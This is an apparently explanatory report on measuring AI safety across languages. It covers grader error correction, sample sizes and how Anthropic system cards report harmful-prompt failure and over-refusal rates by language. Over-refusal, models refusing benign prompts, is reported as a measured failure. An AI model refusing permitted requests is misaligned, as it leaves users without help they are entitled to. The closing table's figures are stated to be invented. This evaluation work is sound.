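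Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether each prompt had kept its harmful intent after translation, but it wrongly rejected 24 unchanged English copyright prompts. All 28 copyright requests that reached this stage dropped out of the study, as did 14 of 17 on chemical and biological harm, for which the checker often returned no verdict. A developer that relies on such a check should count how many prompts it removes for each type of harm.

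### Grader disagreement in ten languages

In January 2026, Vij and colleagues published one of the broadest comparisons of automated and human grading. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). A third model graded the answers, and people then labelled the same answers.

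| Language | Grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These rates don't rank the languages fairly, because the Cantonese and Farsi sets had no jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them. It is also unclear which labels the rates cover. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and 8% disagreement on whether they were refusals, so the 8.3% may mostly reflect refusals.

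The human labels have limits too. In the Japanese test, reviewers could see the grader's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often. Telugu and Farsi had one reviewer each. Korean had four, who often disagreed, and one reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second look.

A useless grader can still have a low disagreement rate. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a grader that labels everything safe disagrees with people only 2% of the time. A grader's *sensitivity* (the share of unsafe answers it labels unsafe) and *specificity* (the share of safe answers it labels safe) are more informative.

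The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate both for 400 answers from each model. People found 81 unsafe answers from the first model, and the grader caught 41 of them, a sensitivity of 51%. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30, or 37%, but the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. The grader never labelled a safe answer unsafe. The first model's failure rate was therefore 10.3% based on the grader's labels, compared with 20.3% based on people's.

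That testing ended around February 2025, and newer graders may be better. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people checked 185 answers. The main grader correctly flagged 14 of the 15 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 6 of the 170 safe ones. With so few unsafe answers, its true sensitivity could be as low as 70%. The study covered only English, Spanish and Chinese, which all have plenty of training data. For one set of Hausa prompts in the audit, a grader agreed with human reviewers only 69.4% of the time.

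### Correcting for the grader's errors

An answer gets an unsafe label if it is unsafe and the grader catches it, or if it is safe and the grader flags it by mistake. Adding the two gives the rate that the developer observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 in Hindi. At a true failure rate of 1%, it correctly flags 0.90% of all answers and wrongly flags another 1.98%, so the observed rate is 2.88%. At a true rate of 2%, the observed rate is 3.76%. A true rise of 1 percentage point therefore appears as a rise of 0.88 points, and the false flags make the observed rates noisier. Under the sample-size formula for separate sets of prompts, the required sample grows from about 2,320 prompts per version to about 6,500 when the observed rates replace the true ones.

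| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate if true rate is 1% | Observed rate if true rate is 2% | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00% | 2.00% | 2,320 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50% | 1.00% | 4,670 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.88% | 3.76% | 6,500 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 5.65% | 6.30% | 20,900 |

False flags increase the number of prompts a test needs more than missed failures do, because nearly all the answers are safe. A test needs fewer prompts with a grader that misses half of all failures but never flags a safe answer than with one that catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of safe answers.

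Grading errors can also create a false gap between languages. If the grader performs as in the table's third row in English and as in its last row in Hindi, a model with a true failure rate of 1% in both languages will appear to fail 2.9% of the time in English and 5.7% in Hindi.

Grading errors also increase the number of prompts a paired comparison needs. In the earlier paired example, 1,100 prompts were enough to detect the rise. With a grader sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, the comparison needs about 5,300 if the grader's errors on the two versions are unrelated. It needs fewer if the grader tends to make the same mistake on both answers to a prompt.

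If the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, by solving the first formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 3.76%, this gives (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.0176/0.88, or 2%. The correction removes the bias but doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed, because dividing by 0.88 enlarges the random variation and the difference by the same factor.

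*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a poor grader. With a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.60, the denominator is 0.10, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for AI agents that handle transactions, argues that an observed failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without human labels, since a grader that never flags anything would also report zero. If human labels show that the grader catches half of all failures, no flags in 1,000 independent answers puts the upper limit at about 0.6%, twice the 0.3% given by the rule of three.

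### How many human labels the correction needs

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. If people have labelled *m*₀ safe answers and *m*₁ unsafe ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *r* is the observed rate from *n* prompts, *p* is the true rate, *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. Increasing *n* shrinks only the first term.

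When failures are rare, the second term is usually the largest. At a true failure rate of 2%, with the grader at 0.90 sensitivity and 0.98 specificity, 200 labelled safe answers give this term a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, however many prompts the developer runs. That is larger than the regression the developer wants to detect. Reducing it to 0.25 points takes about 3,900 labelled safe answers.

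Unsafe answers matter much less here, and 50 of them add a standard error of only about 0.1 points, but they are hard to find. At a failure rate of 2%, people would have to label about 2,500 randomly chosen answers to find 50 unsafe ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling between safe and unsafe answers that makes the confidence interval as short as possible. In this example, the formula above gives its smallest value with about 23 safe answers for each unsafe one.

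A confidence interval for the corrected failure rate should include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation in a study of how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its grader correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. The study redrew both rates and the papers at random 10,000 times and applied the correction each time. That many labels would be far too few for the Hindi part of a safety test. With 3 errors in 94, the rate of false flags could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, while the failure rate the developer wants to measure is only 1% or 2%.

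Measuring a change between versions takes far fewer labels if the grader makes errors at the same rate on both. The false flags then cancel out, so the corrected change is the observed change divided by 0.88. With 200 safe and 50 unsafe labelled answers, uncertainty about the grader's error rates adds only about 0.05 points to the standard error of a 1-point rise.

People could also review every answer the grader flags. If they reject all the false flags, the only remaining errors are missed failures, and the required sample falls from 6,500 prompts per version to about 2,580. The grader would flag around 170 answers across the two versions, so reviewing them would probably take less work than preparing thousands more prompts.

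### When the grader changes between versions

Suppose the developer tested the old version last year and has since switched to a grader with a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.98. The model hasn't changed, and its true failure rate in Hindi is still 1%. The observed rate rises from 2.88% to 3.87%, slightly more than if the true rate had doubled with the same grader.

| Prompts per version | Chance of flagging this false regression |
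|---|---|
| 2,320 | 46% |
| 6,500 | 88% |
| 20,900 | Almost 100% |

A real change of grader can have a much larger effect. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot, switching graders raised the unsafe rate on the same Gemini answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. The choice of grader had much less effect on differences between conditions when the same grader judged both. In the main study, switching graders changed those differences in unsafe rate by at most 1.1 percentage points.

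The developer should therefore save the old version's answers and grade them again with the current grader, even if it thinks the grader hasn't changed. A model accessed through another company's service can change without notice, and two of the services that Zhou and colleagues tested didn't report which exact version of the model had answered.

Even an unchanged grader's error rate can change if an update alters how the model writes. The grader in the Farsi test would miss more refusals if a new version began giving explanations before refusing, and the over-refusal rate would seem to fall. Testers could compare the grader's errors on both versions, but distinguishing a specificity of 0.98 from 0.97 takes about 3,800 labelled safe answers per version. Reviewing every flagged answer takes less work and prevents false flags from appearing as a regression.

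That review can't find the failures the grader missed. If the new version puts more warnings before its harmful answers, the grader's sensitivity might fall from 0.90 to 0.50. If the true failure rate also rose from 1% to 1.8%, the measured rate would be 0.9% for both versions. People also need to label some of the new version's unsafe answers, including ones that open with a warning, and check how many the grader catches.

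## How system cards report safety by language

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and risks. Outsiders who can't run their own multilingual tests depend on it. In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave safety results for each of seven languages, but by July its card for Claude Opus 5 gave only an average over the same seven. The older tables are detailed enough to show what readers lose when a card gives only the average. All the examples here come from Anthropic's cards, and other developers may report more or less.

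### From a table to an average

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has sections on single harmful prompts and single benign ones, but none on languages. By Opus 4.5, Anthropic was comparing results in six languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 added Hindi. It has separate tables of harmless response rates and over-refusal rates by language, but gives error bars only for the averages. The card also has sections on factual honesty in several languages, unexpected switching between languages, and deference to governments in local languages.

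In April 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners for cyber defence. The card has the same two tables in an appendix, again without error bars. Anthropic considered tests of ordinary conversation less relevant to a model with so few users.

The Opus 5 card has neither table. Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt (standing instructions that a product gives the model), Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% (± 0.16%) of the harmful prompts across all seven languages and refused 0.09% (± 0.02%) of the benign ones. The card covers multilingual capability in a separate section, with results from three benchmarks.

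| | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages in the safety test | 7 | The same 7 | The same 7 |
| Safety results by language | Yes | Yes, in an appendix | No |
| Error margin for the average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error margin for each language | No | No | No |
| Number of prompts | 6,000 in total | Not given with the results | Not given with the results |
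| Source of the translations | Not given with the results | Not given with the results | Not given with the results |
| Grader's accuracy in each language | Not given with the results | Not given with the results | Not given with the results |

Some of the missing details may be elsewhere. The Opus 5 card, for example, refers readers to the Claude Sonnet 5 card for most of its methods.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarises the company's newest models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The summaries, dated October 2026, give no safety results by language, though they cover only selected tests and refer readers to the full cards. One reports a small decline on prompts that could encourage disordered eating, where the failure rate was 4.36% for Opus 5.5 and 3.11% for Opus 5, but doesn't break this down by language.

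### Estimating the number of answers

The cards don't give the number of answers used to calculate each language's figure, but a reader can estimate it from the error margins. The estimates in this section, and the intervals and p-values based on them, are inferences and not Anthropic's figures.

Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% (± 0.07%) of benign prompts. If the margin is a 95% interval and the answers are independent, 0.07 points is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.0357 points. Rearranging the usual formula gives:

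*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / SE² = 0.0068 × 0.9932 / 0.000357² ≈ 53,000 answers

That is about 7,600 answers per language if each language has the same number. This is probably the case, because the simple average of the seven published rates is also 0.68%. The total is uncertain because anything from 46,000 to 61,000 answers would give a margin that rounds to 0.07.

The Opus 5 card can be used to check this method. Its main results combine answers with the model's thinking mode on and off, while its results for the claude.ai website include only those with thinking on, so the website test should have about half as many answers. The margins imply about 53,000 answers for the main test and 28,000 for the website test.

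The confidence level is less certain. Anthropic also ran harder tests, in English only, and did publish the number of prompts for those. The Mythos Preview test had 1,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas. With thinking off, the model's harmless response rate was 99.28%, for which a 95% margin would be 0.14 points, exactly the published figure. The Opus 4.6 test had 70,000 harmful prompts, and its margins are slightly too narrow for 95% confidence. For a rate of 99.11%, a 95% margin would be 0.07 points, but the card gives 0.06. Most of the other margins in that test appear to be about 1.7 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the same is true of the multilingual test in the Opus 4.6 card, it had about 5,700 answers per language instead of 7,600.

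The answers also can't all be independent, because many are responses to the same prompt. Anthropic wrote 6,000 harmful and benign prompts for the multilingual test and ran them with thinking on and off. If half the prompts are benign, 7,600 answers per language means about 2.5 per prompt. A correlation of about 0.67 between answers to the same prompt would then give a design effect of 2. If the 6,000 prompts already include the translations, there are about 18 answers per prompt in each language, and the design effect could be much larger.

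### Over-refusals in Opus 4.6

The table shows the over-refusal rates that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6, with two sets of estimated 95% intervals added. Both sets assume 7,600 answers per language, and the set in the last column also assumes a design effect of 2.

| Language | Published rate | Interval if answers are independent | Interval with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.09% | 0.88% to 1.35% | 0.81% to 1.47% |
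| Hindi | 1.06% | 0.85% to 1.32% | 0.78% to 1.44% |
| Korean | 0.82% | 0.64% to 1.05% | 0.58% to 1.16% |
| Chinese | 0.56% | 0.42% to 0.76% | 0.37% to 0.85% |
| French | 0.54% | 0.40% to 0.73% | 0.35% to 0.83% |
| English | 0.37% | 0.26% to 0.53% | 0.22% to 0.62% |
| Russian | 0.35% | 0.24% to 0.51% | 0.21% to 0.60% |

The gap between Arabic and English, about 83 refusals against 28, is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). With a design effect of 2, the p-value is still only 0.0002, and the gap would remain significant at the 5% level until the design effect reached about 7.

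The gap between Korean and French is borderline. Its p-value is 0.04 if the answers are independent and 0.14 with a design effect of 2. Seven languages make 21 possible pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.002. The gap between Arabic and English meets that threshold even with a design effect of 2, but the gap between Korean and French doesn't meet it even if the answers are independent.

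These calculations treat the languages as separate samples, because only Anthropic has the prompt-by-prompt results that a paired comparison would need.

Anthropic noticed the same pattern and suggested that the model is slightly more cautious about sensitive topics in some languages. Translation or grading errors could also produce the pattern, but the table's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide a partial check on both. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.07% of the benign prompts in Arabic and 0.13% in Hindi. If the grader often mistook helpful Arabic answers for refusals, or if the translations made the prompts sound plainly harmful, Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate should have been higher too. The check isn't conclusive, because Sonnet 4.5 refused very little in any language and may have answered awkwardly worded prompts that Opus 4.6 refused.

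The tables also show the gap in over-refusal between Hindi and English closing. The Hindi rate was 1.27 percentage points higher than the English rate for Opus 4.5, 0.69 points higher for Opus 4.6 and 0.03 points higher for Mythos Preview. Readers could have seen the average rate fall without the language tables, but not that Hindi speakers had gained the most.

### A rise in English that the average hid

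Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the average failure rate on harmful prompts rose only from 0.31% to 0.36%, but the English rate rose from 0.52% to 0.89%. No other language changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic nevertheless described the two models as similar, with minimal differences between languages.

Assuming 7,600 independent answers per language, the English rise has a p-value of about 0.006, just below the 0.007 threshold from a Bonferroni correction for seven languages. With a design effect of 2, the p-value is about 0.05, well above that threshold. The evidence is therefore suggestive and would justify a retest on fresh prompts. A reader who saw only the average would have had no reason to ask for one.

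English also had the highest failure rate of the seven languages, almost seven times the Arabic rate of 0.13%. The grader may catch more unsafe answers in English, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. When Anthropic retested Opus 4.6 for the Mythos Preview card, the model's failure rate was 1.63% in English and 0.29% in Arabic. For the grader alone to explain this difference, it would have to be nearly six times as likely to catch an unsafe answer in English as in Arabic. Mythos Preview's published Arabic failure rate of 2.10% would then correspond to a true rate of about 12%, or more if the grader also misses some failures in English.

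Opus 4.5 also did better on Anthropic's harder English-only test, failing on 0.72% of the harmful prompts, compared with 0.82% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said that the difference was statistically significant, partly because of the large number of samples, but that a qualitative review found no meaningful difference in safety.

Both statements can be true. The difference is one more unsafe answer per 1,000 harmful prompts. With 140,000 independent answers from each model, its 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points. If Anthropic had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 0.2 points, the result would have passed a non-inferiority test, and readers wouldn't have had to rely on a review they couldn't see. But Anthropic made several versions of each prompt and ran them with thinking on and off, so the answers may be correlated. A design effect above 2.4 would make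 the difference statistically non-significant.

For English in the multilingual test, however, the estimated 95% interval for the rise is 0.1 to 0.6 points, so the result wouldn't meet a limit of 0.2 points, or even 0.5.

### When the prompts change between cards

Developers revise their tests, so the same model can have different scores in different cards. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic added prompts about illegal drugs, separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and reorganised its child-safety prompts. It then retested Opus 4.6. The table gives failure rates on harmful prompts.

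| Language | Opus 4.6, February card | Opus 4.6, April card | Mythos Preview, April card |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 1.63% | 2.36% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 0.29% | 2.10% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.64% | 2.47% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.84% | 2.22% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.49% | 1.99% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.80% | 2.03% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 0.41% | 1.94% |
| Average | 0.36% | 0.73% | 2.16% |

The average failure rate of Opus 4.6 doubled between the February and April cards, although the model was the same. Mythos Preview's Hindi failure rate in the April card was nearly nine times the rate for Opus 4.6 in the February card, but nearly five times as high when both models were tested on the same prompts.

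That is still a large increase. Anthropic attributes the rise in the average almost entirely to the new prompts about illegal drugs. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these prompts, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. If drug prompts make up about one sixteenth of the test, a gap of at least 20 percentage points on them adds at least 1.25 points to the average, which is most of the 1.43-point rise.

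The card calls the differences between languages for Mythos Preview minimal, and the figures support this. The highest and lowest failure rates are 0.53 points apart. If the true rate were the same in all seven languages and each had about 8,000 independent answers, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.44 points.

But the increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview varied by language. It was 0.73 points in English and averaged 1.55 points in the other six languages, with the largest rise in Chinese (1.83 points). The difference between the English and Chinese rises is probably too large to be due to chance, even with a design effect of 2. A developer testing only in English would have seen about half the average rise in the other languages. Mythos Preview's rates alone don't show this difference, because English started from a higher rate and the rates ended up similar.

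Readers can make this comparison only because Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 again on the new prompts. They can't do the same for the Mythos Preview and Opus 5 cards, because none of the five models compared in the Opus 5 card is in the Mythos Preview table. The Opus 5 card attributes differences from earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates". Opus 5's failure rate is 3.66%, about ten times the 0.36% that Opus 4.6 had in its own card. Readers can't tell from these two figures alone how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompts.

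It would help if the developer kept a fixed set of prompts in every language and reported its results separately from those on the revised set. Alternatively, each new card could include at least one model from the previous card, with its results by language on both the old and new prompts. A fixed set eventually becomes too easy or ends up in a model's training data, so the developer would have to replace part of it from time to time.

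### What the Opus 5 average can hide

Comparisons within the Opus 5 card are more reliable because they don't mix scores from different cards. Without a system prompt, the failure rate rose from 2.54% for Opus 4.8 to 3.66% for Opus 5, which means 44% more unsafe answers. The rise of 1.12 percentage points is more than ten standard errors, or more than seven with a design effect of 2, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

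Anthropic says the new score is slightly below those of recent models and attributes the decline to Opus 5 sometimes giving too much practical detail about illegal drugs and disordered eating. The instructions on claude.ai partly correct this, and Opus 5's failure rate there was 1.46%, compared with 1.21% for Opus 4.8.

The card doesn't report which of the seven languages were affected. The failure rate could have risen by 1.12 points in all of them, or by 7.8 points in Hindi and not at all in the others. A rise only in Hindi is unlikely if the cause is a general tendency to give too much detail. But in the comparison of Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, a rise driven mostly by one topic was twice as large in some languages as in English.

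An average puts an upper limit on each language's rate. If the seven language slices are the same size, no language can have a rate more than seven times the average, because the other six rates can't be below zero. The average over-refusal rate for Opus 5 is 0.09%, so no language in the test can have a rate much above 0.6%, and the 1.27-point gap between Hindi and English in Opus 4.5 can't have returned. For failures, the limit is 26%, which is too high to be useful.

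Anthropic's own data could reveal a rise in one language's failure rate that the published average would hide. If the Opus 5 test had about 7,600 independent answers per language, it would have 80% power to detect a rise of about 0.9 percentage points from a failure rate of 3.66% in one language. A rise of that size in Hindi alone would raise the seven-language average by only 0.13 points, less than the published margin of 0.16.

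| | Independent answers | Design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest rise in one language that its own results would reveal | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Smallest rise in one language that would show up in the average | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

These figures are for separate samples at a two-sided 5% significance level, without a correction for testing seven languages. A paired comparison could detect smaller rises.

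### The case for shorter tables

The best reason for leaving out the language results is *saturation*, when models do so well on a test that it hardly distinguishes between them. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes both multilingual tests as nearly saturated. When every language has a harmless response rate above 99%, most readers may learn very little from a table of tiny differences.

But the same card says the tests are still useful for identifying clear regressions, which is what a release test is for. Saturation is also a weaker argument in the case of Opus 5, because its 3.66% failure rate leaves much more room for languages to differ than there was in February, when the card still had the tables. The argument holds better for over-refusals, where an average of 0.09% already limits how high the rate in any one language can be.

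Space is another possible reason, because system cards have become long. The one for Opus 5 has more than 190 pages. But a table of harmful-prompt results for five models in seven languages has only 35 numbers, and the developer could put it in an appendix, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, or publish it as a data file.

A table by language can also lead readers to treat noise as a finding. A reader of the over-refusal table for Opus 4.6 might conclude that the model is more cautious in Chinese (0.56%) than in French (0.54%), when the difference is probably one or two refusals. Printing error margins would be a better response to this problem than removing the results. Anthropic already calculates margins for the averages, and adding them for each language would require no new tests.

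A developer may also worry that attackers would use the table to choose a language. The concern would be serious if one language had a failure rate of 25%, and the developer should then fix the problem before publishing the figure. The risk is small for gaps like those in the Opus 4.6 table, because the model refused at least 99% of harmful prompts in every language and an attacker can easily try several languages anyway.

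Anthropic could easily add the number of prompts, which it already gives for other tests. Its summary of Haiku 5.5 lists 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones for the election test, so readers can tell that the 0.33% refusal rate on legitimate requests is a single refusal. For a coding test, Anthropic reports that the model received 61 harmful requests ten times each, so readers know that the 610 answers come from only 61 prompts. Giving the number of prompts and the number of repeats for each language would remove most of the guesswork in this section.

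### A minimal reporting table

A useful table can be short, because details that apply to every language, such as the confidence level, the number of answers per prompt and the date the prompts last changed, fit in a brief note. The note should also record whether both versions had the same prompts and grader, and include the largest rise that the developer decided before testing to accept.

In this example, both versions answer each prompt once, the same grader labels all the answers, and people review every answer it flags. The developer has set the largest acceptable rise at 1 percentage point. **All the figures in the table are invented.**

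| | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Source of the prompts | Written in English | Machine translation, corrected by a native speaker | Machine translation, corrected by a native speaker |
| Failure rate, old version | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Failure rate, new version | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Prompts newly failed / newly fixed | 12 / 10 | 26 / 6 | 8 / 5 |
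| Change in points (95% interval) | +0.1 (−0.4 to +0.6) | +1.0 (+0.4 to +1.6) | +0.6 (−0.8 to +2.0) |
| Minimum detectable change | 0.7 points | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Known unsafe answers that the grader caught | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Incoherent answers, old / new version | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 7.0% / 5.8% |

A second table with the same rows would cover over-refusals. It would use benign prompts instead of harmful ones and give the grader's accuracy at recognising refusals. If some prompts are rewordings of others, the table also needs the number of distinct requests.

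In these invented results, the new version passes in English because the interval ends below 1 point. It fails in Hindi because the developer can't rule out a rise of more than 1 point. The Hindi failure rate has also doubled, and the whole interval is above zero, so the developer has found a regression.

The Swahili result is inconclusive. The rise isn't significant, but the sample is too small to detect a rise of less than about 2 points, and the interval includes rises well above the limit. The grader also missed a third of the known unsafe answers, so the true failure rates are probably about 1.5 times those in the table. The developer needs more Swahili prompts and a better grader before it can say whether the new version is acceptable.
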